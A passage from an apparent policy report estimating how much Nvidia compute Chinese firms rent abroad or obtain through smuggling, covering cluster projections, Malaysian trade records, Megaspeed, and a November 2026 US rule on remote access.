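**Oracle and ByteDance.** In June 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer for AI chips. They expected the two companies' largest shared cluster to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, and possibly two gigawatts by 2028. Grunewald later projected that the cluster might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by summer 2026. At 600 to 700 megawatts, that would be around 2.6 kilowatts per B300-equivalent, somewhat more than Aolani's 2.1, so the projected chip count is plausible for that much power.

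Neither company has published a count that would confirm the projection. The closest check is Epoch AI's figure of 584,000 H100e for DayOne's Nusajaya site. Since Oracle and ByteDance are DayOne's two main customers, the site may well be part of the shared cluster. If it is most of the cluster, the projection was about right, and adding the two figures would count the same chips twice. If the site and the cluster are separate and ByteDance uses both, Chinese companies probably reach much more than a million H100e abroad.

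ByteDance's share of the cluster is also uncertain. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write only that it is widely believed that most of Oracle's AI chips in Southeast Asia go to ByteDance. If ByteDance had 80% of the cluster, it would have 500,000 H100e.

**Aolani and ByteDance.** The Wall Street Journal reported this plan in March 2026. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* explains that the 36,000 chips would come in about 500 racks of 72. Nvidia reportedly had no objection. Reuters, TechRepublic and The Decoder repeat the Journal's 36,000 figure without independently confirming it.

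In September, Aolani said it expected to add 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to over 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 for everything it had installed or arranged before. Unless Aolani left some chips out of its total, the full ByteDance cluster could not have been running by September, because even if all 26,000 were B200s used by ByteDance, they would equal 65,000 H100e, not the cluster's 90,000.

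Aolani committed to 80 megawatts in Malaysia for 2026. At its own figure for power per chip, that would support about 38,000 chips, so Aolani seems to have found enough power for the original plan.

Tencent's Japanese contract is large enough to matter to the company but small next to ByteDance's. Garcia Herrero reported in November 2026 that deals in Japan were already under review, so Tencent may never use all 15,000 chips. INF Tech's cluster was running, but it is less than a hundredth of the Oracle cluster's projected size. For Alibaba, the report about the YTL site identifies a location and an operator but gives no usable chip count, so the table can't show whether Alibaba rents a lot or a little.

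Loans give some idea of how much compute may come later. Garcia Herrero writes that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a ByteDance loan reportedly meant for data centres in Southeast Asia, which implies a total of about $29.5 billion. At the price of Aolani's planned cluster ($2.5 billion for 90,000 H100e), the whole loan would buy just over a million H100e, as much as IFP estimates all Chinese companies now reach abroad. ByteDance would get fewer if the loan also had to pay for buildings and electricity, and Nvidia may not be allowed to deliver the chips.

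### How much depends on one cluster

If Chinese companies reach one million H100e abroad, a cluster of 625,000 H100e would be 62% of that total. Grunewald counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s rather than 2.5, which would raise the cluster to 950,000 H100e, or 95% of the total. The 62% is the better comparison because ChinaTalk measured its million by 8-bit speed, and Grunewald's higher ratio must reflect something else.

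The national estimates are therefore very sensitive to what happened at one group of buildings. Suppose ChinaTalk's remote median of 1,026,000 H100e includes the cluster at its projected size. Without the cluster, the offshore share would be:

(1,026 − 625) / (2,842 − 625) = 401 / 2,217 ≈ 18%

That is half of the original 36%. If the estimate of the cluster's size is off by 20%, the error is 125,000 H100e, about twice the combined size of Tencent's two contracts, INF Tech's cluster and ByteDance's chips in Norway.

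King's lower bound shows how easily an estimator can get this wrong. Her 670,000 H100e of reported rentals could include either the Oracle cluster at 625,000 or the other deals reported by then, but not both. If she counted Aolani's chips, Tencent's chips in Japan and INF Tech's chips in full, she could have counted at most 537,000 for Oracle. Including all three and the whole projected cluster would raise her minimum to about 760,000.

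The contracts are just as concentrated by country. About 95% of the compute in the table is in Southeast Asia, most of it probably in Johor. Garcia Herrero puts the region's share lower, at two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand. Her figure is probably closer to the truth, because the table leaves out every deal without a published chip count. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think Oracle also has a few sizeable deals with ByteDance in the United States, notably in Northern Virginia, and Garcia Herrero mentions ByteDance data centres in Finland.

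Her two-thirds figure also allows a rough check of the one-million estimate. The Oracle cluster, Aolani's 26,000 chips and INF Tech's add up to about 696,000 H100e in Southeast Asia. If that were two-thirds of the total, Chinese companies would reach about 1.04 million H100e abroad. This fits ChinaTalk's and IFP's estimates very well, but the sum excludes Alibaba's chips and any undisclosed cluster in the region. Adding just the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported, counting them all as H100s rented to Chinese customers, raises the total to about 1.25 million. With IFP's figure for compute inside China, the offshore share would then be 26% instead of 22%.

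If the Oracle cluster reached its projected size, one million is more likely to be too low than too high. If it reached only half that size, the same calculation without Megaspeed gives about 575,000, well below both estimates. A reliable count of the chips in this cluster would narrow the range more than finding another dozen contracts like INF Tech's.

ByteDance accounts for 92% of the compute in the table. Its real share must be lower, since the table attributes no compute to Alibaba. If Alibaba had all of Megaspeed's chips, ByteDance's share would fall to 79%. But it is hard to find a plausible figure for Alibaba or Tencent that would put either company ahead of ByteDance. A national offshore share of 22% or 36% therefore largely reflects ByteDance's compute abroad.

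### Evidence that companies trained models there

A chip that serves TikTok users in Jakarta counts towards the offshore share as much as one that trains a new model. Evidence on whether Chinese developers use the compute for training comes mostly from journalists' sources.

The Wall Street Journal's June 2025 story of the four engineers with hard drives leaves little doubt about the purpose, but it describes only one company's project. The Financial Times' report that November covers two of the largest developers, Alibaba and ByteDance. The two newspapers described different episodes, so it is unlikely that both were wrong about the practice.

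After the June reports worried investors, MIDF Research, a Malaysian research house, assured them that data-centre projects would continue, according to w.media's *Pipeline data center projects unaffected by alleged Chinese AI training in Malaysia* (2025). MIDF based this on the number of new tenders and the progress of construction, which are good evidence about the building industry but do not show what the tenants were running.

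ByteDance's plans suggest that it would use the Aolani cluster for both research and development and inference. Reuters reported that the company wanted the chips for AI research and development outside China. According to The Decoder, ByteDance already had more than a dozen AI apps and wanted to challenge Google and OpenAI worldwide, which would also take a lot of inference. No published figure divides the chips between the two uses, and ByteDance could switch chips between them as demand changed.

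Even the small clusters are big enough for serious training. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, INF Tech's chips could repeat V3's training run, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, in about 20 days. The best models of late 2026 need far more compute than V3, which dates from the end of 2024. A start-up with 2,300 rented chips could still train a useful model, or run many of the smaller experiments that precede a large training run.

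Having so many new Nvidia chips in one cluster helps ByteDance with the largest training runs. The national total includes ByteDance's chips in Johor, but DeepSeek and Moonshot cannot train on them because ByteDance holds the contract.

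## Trade records, and the line between rented and smuggled chips

Known contracts cover only the deals that someone announced or leaked. Sales and customs records cover many more chips and are good evidence of how many went to a country, but they rarely identify the user. A chip that Malaysia imported may be used by Alibaba in Johor, by an American cloud company nearby, or in a data centre in Shanghai.

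### Where a chip is billed, shipped and used

Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing address and does not have to disclose where the chips physically went (TrendForce, 2025), so its Singapore revenue is easy to misread. If a Singapore cloud company buys $1 billion of servers, installs them in Johor and rents them to Alibaba, Nvidia books $1 billion of revenue in Singapore and Malaysian customs record $1 billion of imports. Alibaba appears in neither record, and the servers may never have been in Singapore.

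High revenue in Singapore is therefore not evidence of smuggling, and the Singapore figure can also leave out chips that Chinese companies use. For example, if Oracle pays for the chips in ByteDance's cluster from the United States, Nvidia counts the sale as US revenue.

Import records at least give a location. Malaysia imported $4.9 billion of GPUs in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce. Imports from February to April 2025 equalled about an eighth of the revenue Nvidia had forecast for the quarter. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents chips to Alibaba, paid an average of about $34,000 per chip. At that price, Malaysia's imports over the 16 months would be about 335,000 chips, or 335,000 to 840,000 H100e depending on the mix of H100s and B200s.

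Some of those chips were probably for American companies, and some may not have been AI chips. World Trade Atlas, a site that analyses trade statistics, warns that the product codes it uses cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

The Malaysian government also has trouble identifying the users. It lacked proper records on chip customers in the country, so at the start of December 2026 it asked Washington which firms were importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

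Trade records are more useful for checking how much compute is inside China than how much Chinese companies use abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, launched in October 2026, that combines customs records with domestic production. It puts about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. If the 10% also held at the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, China had about 2 million, a little more than ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. Such a database would count ByteDance's chips in Johor as Malaysian, so it cannot be used to estimate the compute Chinese companies use abroad.

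### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

A shipment between two countries should appear twice in official statistics, as one country's export and the other's import. Economists call these mirror records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, which is $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

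Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. A smuggler has good reason to keep restricted servers out of Malaysia's export records but less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, since selling such chips is legal in China. For part of the period, though, smugglers had less reason to hide exports from Malaysia, because it began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips only in 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

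Legal trade through a third country or territory could also explain a good deal of the gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they expect the goods to go. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it to a buyer in Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore, without either misreporting anything. The two customs services may also classify the same machine differently, one as a server and the other as computer parts.

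Other common causes are too small to matter much here. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out, but adding 10% to Malaysia's figure to cover them raises it only to $0.66 billion. Servers that left in one year and arrived in the next would affect only the ends of a two-year period.

The gap may also include servers without restricted chips. It would be much stronger evidence of smuggling if no similar gap existed in 2021, before the controls, and if Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong did not rise in step with China's recorded imports.

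If the whole $3.2 billion was smuggled Nvidia servers, they would equal roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100e at the manufacturers' prices Epoch AI uses for its two largest smuggling cases. Epoch thinks resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high. If Chinese importers declared the resale prices, the total would be only 90,000 to 140,000 H100e.

The shipment that Malaysian customs officers intercepted in October 2026 was worth $12.2 million, or 0.4% of the gap. In June they had seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In both cases the servers were bound for elsewhere in Asia, though not necessarily China. The seizures show that officials find some suspicious shipments, but they are weak evidence about whether $3 billion of goods got through in the previous two years.

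### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of smuggled chips is the most detailed. Its median is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It excludes chips that Chinese customers use abroad. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the flow separately at each end and combined the results.

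On the supply side, Epoch listed alleged cases totalling about 282,000 H100e. Two make up almost 90% of the total. One is the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed, equivalent to 111,000 H100e. The other is a scheme that prosecutors say diverted $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, which Epoch puts at 141,000 H100e. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Supermicro's co-founder had pleaded not guilty. The case did not name the company itself.

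Epoch allows for these doubts. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then reduces the total for inaccurate reports (a median accuracy of 80%) and divides it by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators have detected (a median of 25%). Using the middle of each range gives:

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

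The 30,000 covers all the smaller cases. Epoch's own simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this end, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Almost all of that interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The calculation above gives about 190,000 H100e if investigators have detected 80% of smuggling, and 1.5 million if they have detected 10%. Epoch based its median of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. I do not put much weight on that comparison, but it is hard to think of a better one.

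Dividing by 0.25 also magnifies any mistake in the list, because each H100e in a listed case adds 0.8 / 0.25, or 3.2 H100e, to the result. The missing Megaspeed chips total 111,000 H100e, so counting them as having gone to China raises this end of the estimate by about 355,000 H100e.

Epoch estimated smuggling from the buyers' end by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. Typical values, 75 sellers with about 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the figure to about 145,000. The median estimate from this end, over both years, is 700,000 H100e.

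Epoch combines the two ends by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the supply end. Averaging narrows the interval, because a high draw from one model is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified if the models' errors are independent, but both models use some of the same cases and news reports, so the combined interval is probably too narrow.

Epoch's result is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because Epoch assumes faster chips. For 2025, Epoch estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more compute, measured in H100e, because it thinks about half of that year's smuggled chips were B200s or B300s.

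The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) looked for individual transactions instead. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At the price the universities paid, the shipments would contain about 440 chips. Together, the two sets total around 500 chips, or 0.1% of the 466,000 in Epoch's estimate.

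That is a very low minimum, and C4ADS considers it almost certainly an undercount because it includes only chips explicitly mentioned in a document. The evidence for each chip is better than anything in a simulation, but it does not help in choosing between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

At the other extreme, SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That converts to between 0.9 and 2.1 million H100e, and even the low end is above Epoch's median. At the manufacturers' prices in Epoch's list of cases, the hardware would have cost about $23 billion to $30 billion. This is seven to nine times the gap in the Malaysian records, so most of the chips would have had to come through other countries or be missing from the Chinese server statistics. That is possible, and SemiAnalysis may also be counting chips that arrived in 2026, but the trade records don't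 provide enough support for a figure this large.

With ChinaTalk's medians for the other sources, Epoch's interval gives an offshore share between 26% and 38%. SemiAnalysis's figure gives between 23% and 31%.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed belongs in the literature on both renting and smuggling. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). By November 2025 it had imported 136,000 chips in servers worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Grunewald.

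An audit at the US government's request left about 50,000 of the chips unaccounted for. Nvidia then visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), has said Nvidia "counted every one". The company has not published how many it found in the warehouses. It told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

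The mention of warehouses suggests that some chips may be in storage, a possibility that both literatures tend to miss. A stored chip is neither rented nor smuggled, and it adds nothing to the compute that Chinese companies can use. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips were waiting for a data centre, it would be wrong to count them as either rented or smuggled.

The company's purchases may also account for part of the Malaysian trade gap. Epoch values the 50,000 chips at about $1.7 billion, just over half of the $3.2 billion gap. If the chips did go from Malaysia to China, Juniewicz and Epoch's April estimate both include them, using different records, and adding the trade gap to the list of cases would count them twice. The Supermicro servers are less likely to overlap with the gap. According to Grunewald, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion of them, which would have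 needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

Two people who know Alice Huang said that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That would be more than half of all the chips Epoch estimates were smuggled through 2025. Grunewald considers it unclear how much of the $7.5 billion overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases. At the end of November, Free Malaysia Today carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. The report is evidence that restricted chips are in China, but Huang's link to the data centre alone doesn't establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

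### Rented, smuggled or both

Whether a chip counts towards the offshore share depends on where it is, not on whether it was obtained legally. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, and Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. If BIS decided that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, its purchases might have needed licences, but the chips in Malaysia would still be compute reached abroad.

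Smuggled chips can also be rented. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings suggest that Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings. An estimate of overseas compute based on everything Chinese developers pay in rent would wrongly count those servers as abroad.

An estimate that adds rented chips to smuggled ones can count the same chips twice. Suppose one researcher's list of rentals includes all 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported, and another's list of smuggling cases includes the 50,000 of those that Nvidia could not find. Each list is defensible, but adding them would count the 50,000 twice and give a total of 186,000.

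An example using 100,000 H100e, slightly less than Epoch's figure for the missing chips, shows the effect most clearly. The table starts from ChinaTalk's medians and corrects one possible error at a time.

| Error in the original count | Reached abroad (H100e) | Total (H100e) | Offshore share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,026,000 | 2,842,000 | 36.1% |
| Counted as rented, but in China | 926,000 | 2,842,000 | 32.6% |
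| Counted as smuggled, but rented abroad | 1,126,000 | 2,842,000 | 39.6% |
| Counted as both, but rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2,742,000 | 37.4% |
| Counted as both, but in China | 926,000 | 2,742,000 | 33.8% |

Putting the chips in the wrong category changes the share by 3.5 percentage points. Counting them twice changes it by only 1.3 or 2.3 points, because the duplicate also inflates the total.

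Chips can also change category. If Alibaba rented a server in Malaysia in 2024 and somebody shipped it to Shanghai in 2025, its chips belong under compute reached abroad for the first year and smuggled chips for the second. An estimate that adds rentals from 2024 reports to smuggling from 2025 reports will count them twice, even if every report was accurate when it appeared.

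## What the US rule of November 2026 revealed about dependence

Customs records rarely name the company that uses a chip. Some users became easier to identify in November 2026, because the United States began to restrict rentals and Chinese developers had to consider what they might lose. Some developers told investors about the possible losses, and people close to others talked to reporters.

### What the rule requires

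*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, meaning it applies while the agency collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. According to New York Times reporting cited in ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), BIS issued the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, whom US officials suspected of spying for China. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

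Formally, the rule controls chips, not the sale of computing time. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), thinks the rule greatly narrows but does not entirely overturn the agency's old position that cloud computing falls outside export controls.

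The rule uses the headquarters test that BIS already applied to shipments, and it covers indirect access as well as direct rental. ByteDance's Singapore company Spring, which rents chips in Norway, therefore counts as a Chinese customer.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit works out as:

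1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP per H100

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives the same figure, or about 330 B200s. The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. It also applies across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and balance work over a network as one unit. An operator could not avoid the limit just by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings.

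All the contracts with a known number of chips are far above this limit. INF Tech's small cluster in Indonesia is almost eight times the limit, and Oracle's cluster for ByteDance would be more than 800 times the limit at its projected size. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, 750 H100s would take about five months to repeat that model's training run. To keep a million H100e abroad without any licences, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unconnected data centres.

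Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for Oracle, which needs a steady supply of new chips, but weaker for a small operator with a full building and no plans to expand. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers later also needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase of the chips.

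The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat. ByteDance could benefit most, since TikTok depends on recommendations. But the same Nvidia chips can often train language models too, so BIS would need to know what ByteDance was running on them, and cloud providers generally say they do not monitor that.

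The rule's effect on rentals inside the United States is less clear. The text refers to data centres "wherever located", but a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, and BIS presents the rule as a control on foreign data centres. If the rule does not cover American data centres, Chinese companies could keep part of their remote compute by moving it there.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this part if the supplier reports the transactions, which Stan says it must do monthly. Oracle could therefore bring chips to Johor for an American customer without a licence, but it would need one to use them for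 ByteDance above the limit. A Malaysian cloud company would need a licence in both cases.

### How companies reacted

BIS did not publish an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies were renting. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives no figure, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the agency did not quantify it. (An executive order had changed the agency's term from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence".) The 12 million TPP figure is a limit for a data centre, not an estimate of rented compute. BIS was still mapping the rentals in August, so it may not have had a national figure.

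Chinese companies began reacting before the rule. On 12 November, three people familiar with the matter said that these companies were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity, some companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller AI labs were considering the same.

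These companies evidently valued rented Nvidia chips and did not think they could easily replace them. But the sources gave no quantities and mostly described discussions. A company might also reserve chips it does not yet need if it expects a shortage, so any contracts signed that week would be poor evidence of how much compute Chinese companies were already using.

Tencent's statement is better evidence because it came from a named executive speaking to investors. On an earnings call on 18 November, the company said the rule "sets everyone back in China." Its president, Martin Lau, said everyone would have less advanced compute, regardless of when they started leasing or building capacity abroad. He thought the rule would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models.

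Lau's remark suggests that he expected existing capacity to suffer as well as new projects. It also supports earlier reports that Chinese companies use their chips abroad for training, not only to serve foreign customers. Tencent's known contracts come to only 52,500 H100e. Either the company has other large, unreported rentals, or even a modest number of new chips makes a difference to its training. Lau did not say how much of Tencent's compute was abroad.

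He had a reason to stress that the problem affected everyone, because investors are more likely to forgive a late model if Tencent's rivals will be late too. An executive can also have reasons to play down the harm, since admitting that the company relies heavily on American chips may alarm investors and attract attention in Washington.

Alibaba was more cautious a day later, saying the rule could affect some of its plans to expand data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. Its AI cloud and computing revenue had just risen 53% in a year, to almost 61 billion yuan ($9 billion). Much of Alibaba's AI-related cloud revenue comes from China. The consultant Jacob Cooke told the Associated Press that there was still a lot of "untapped demand" there. But Alibaba has trained models in Southeast Asia, so it could lose little revenue at first and still have trouble developing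 its next model.

ByteDance probably rents more chips abroad than any other Chinese company, but it is privately held and has no public earnings calls, so public statements to investors don't cover the most important case.

### Delayed models

Z.AI, a smaller developer also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. By the end of the month it was aiming for the end of the year, and the new restrictions could delay the model to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to KIberblick's summary of reports by Reuters and The Information.

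The chip rule can't be responsible for all of this. It took effect with less than two weeks of November left, and data centres had until February to apply for licences. The Business Times says the restrictions threaten further delays, and it names a crackdown on distillation as another cause of trouble. A developer that can no longer rely on distillation may need more time even if it keeps all its chips. Z.AI had also already been short of compute since January.

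The causes are somewhat easier to separate in Moonshot's forecast, which is specifically about losing all its overseas compute. Moonshot expects that loss to at least double the six months between its major releases, which would mean Kimi K4 would not appear until about the middle of 2027. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive in developing K3.

If Moonshot's pace depended only on its total compute, a doubled interval would mean that at least half of its compute was abroad. By the same reasoning, losing the 22% implied by IFP's forecast would lengthen the interval to 7.7 months, and losing ChinaTalk's 36% would lengthen it to 9.4 months. Moonshot therefore seems to depend more on foreign data centres than the average Chinese company.

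But half is only a rough guess. Moonshot also needs chips to serve its customers, and if it lost compute, it might cut only research. Suppose it uses 60% of its compute for research and has 30% of its compute abroad. If it lost that 30% and kept serving the same customers, its research compute would fall by half, and releases might take twice as long. The same forecast can fit an offshore share of 30% or 50%. The forecast could also be exaggerated, since it comes from insiders, who may want to influence the debate about the rule.

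At the same time, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200 to China, although the Trump administration had approved some sales. The halt will make later delays harder to interpret. It affects legal imports, not rentals. Few H200s had reached mainland China, so the halt removed little existing compute, but it closed off a legal replacement for rented chips.

Importing the chips into the five countries also requires a licence, so a cloud company in Malaysia may postpone a cluster because it lacks one, even if none of its customers is Chinese. Any total of delayed or cancelled data-centre business would include such projects and so overstate the part that Chinese customers had rented.

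Comparing developers may be more useful in 2027 than adding up losses. DeepSeek could still train in China in late 2025, while Moonshot relied on chips abroad for K3. If Moonshot's releases slow down much more than DeepSeek's, its reliance on rented chips abroad is a likely reason. If both slow down equally, the distillation crackdown or the chip shortage inside China would be a better explanation. The comparison would be less reliable if DeepSeek has since begun renting abroad too.

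### Rhodium Group's scenarios

On 2 December, the research firm Rhodium Group published *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two scenarios for US policy. In one, President Trump makes a deal under which Chinese companies rent through American hyperscalers. In the other, Washington strictly enforces its limits on remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

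| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American hyperscalers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These ratios imply that Chinese companies would have about 42% less compute in 2027 under strict enforcement than under the deal, if US compute is the same in both scenarios. Rhodium also says strict enforcement would raise the American lead from 6 times to 12 times. That would mean Chinese companies lose half their compute, if the 6 is Rhodium's forecast for 2027 without strict enforcement rather than the 2026 level.

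IFP's forecast leads to a similar result. It projects that Chinese companies will have access to 8.8 million H100e at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million abroad, and implies that about 1.4 million H100e of American-designed chips would enter China during that year. Without either, Chinese companies would have 4.6 million H100e, or 48% less. If they lost only the compute abroad, they would have 32% less, and an American lead of 6 times would grow to about 9 times.

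The rental limit alone can't explain Rhodium's doubling, because rentals account for only about two-thirds of it by IFP's numbers. The agreement between Rhodium and IFP is also weak confirmation, since Rhodium may have used some of the same estimates of Chinese compute.

How much compute Chinese companies would lose without foreign chips in 2030 depends heavily on what China can make at home by then. Strict enforcement would leave them with about 71% less compute than the deal would if domestic production falls short of expectations, compared with 40% less if it grows quickly.

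Rhodium expects a muddled path between the two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls. BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal, so the rule could support anything from a near-total ban to a system in which Oracle keeps serving ByteDance under licence.

### Would companies find other chips?

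Opponents of tighter controls, including Jensen Huang, argue that such controls would speed China's shift to its own chips and lose a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Supporters, including the American AI developer Anthropic and many of Washington's technology hawks, think the US lead in compute can be decisive only for a limited time. They therefore consider it worthwhile to delay China by a year or two, even if it eventually replaces the American chips.

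Both sides could be right about the direction and still disagree about the speed. IFP forecasts that compute from Chinese-designed chips inside China will grow by roughly 1.0 million H100e in 2027. That would only just replace the compute Chinese companies reached abroad at the end of 2026, and replacing the 2.8 million H100e expected at the end of 2027 would take almost three such increases. Chinese developers also rarely train their largest models on domestic chips, so the same number of H100e in domestic chips would not fully replace the compute they use abroad.

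Alibaba may be better placed than most. In September, its chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China. But a chip designer still needs a factory to make its chips, and the November rule also makes it harder to use a foreign one. It gives foreign factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country does not need a licence. More Chinese designers will therefore have to compete for limited capacity at home.

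*Smuggling* is faster than building factories, but it would have to grow a great deal. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in 312,000 H100e in 2025, and at that rate they would need more than three years to replace the million H100e abroad. The new licences for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also cover some of the main smuggling routes. On the other hand, developers who lose their rentals will probably pay more for smuggled chips, and operators who lose their Chinese customers may have chips to sell. Some servers could move from Johor to Shanghai, which would reduce the offshore share without reducing China's total compute.

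Moving the rentals to other countries looks like the weakest option if companies intend to obey the rule. The licence for serving Chinese customers applies worldwide, so a cluster in Japan or Norway needs one just as a cluster in Malaysia does. Only the general chip licence is specific to the five countries. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

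A Chinese developer could evade the rule by renting through a firm whose owners are hard to trace, or by keeping its use in each data centre below 750 H100s. Small separate clusters would be enough for much inference and many experiments, but would be a poor substitute for one large cluster when training a leading model. Hidden ownership is the more serious problem because it could preserve access to large clusters. The rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' owners, but a supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the Chinese use. The earlier disputes over Megaspeed's ownership and customers show how long such use can take to establish.

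James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, expects the rule to cut off a huge portion of Chinese companies' compute. That seems plausible for the first half of 2027 if BIS refuses most licences, since none of the replacements could supply a million H100e so quickly. It is much less certain for 2030.

### What licences could reveal

The rule could let the US government count the chips that serve Chinese companies, a figure outside estimators lack. An export licence application normally identifies the goods, their quantity and value, and the companies that will receive and use them. If every data centre above the limit applied by 17 February, BIS could add up the quantities for Chinese users and check, for example, whether Oracle's cluster for ByteDance has 250,000 B300-equivalents.

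BIS has asked for this kind of information before. Its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient of the chips to screen its remote users. Exporters also have to give BIS lists of any intended remote users that are in China or have a Chinese parent company, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. BIS could make similar lists a condition of the new licences.

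The monthly reports would be less informative. They cover shipments to American-headquartered companies in the five countries, so they should show how many chips Oracle or Microsoft receives in Malaysia, but not necessarily which customers use the chips.

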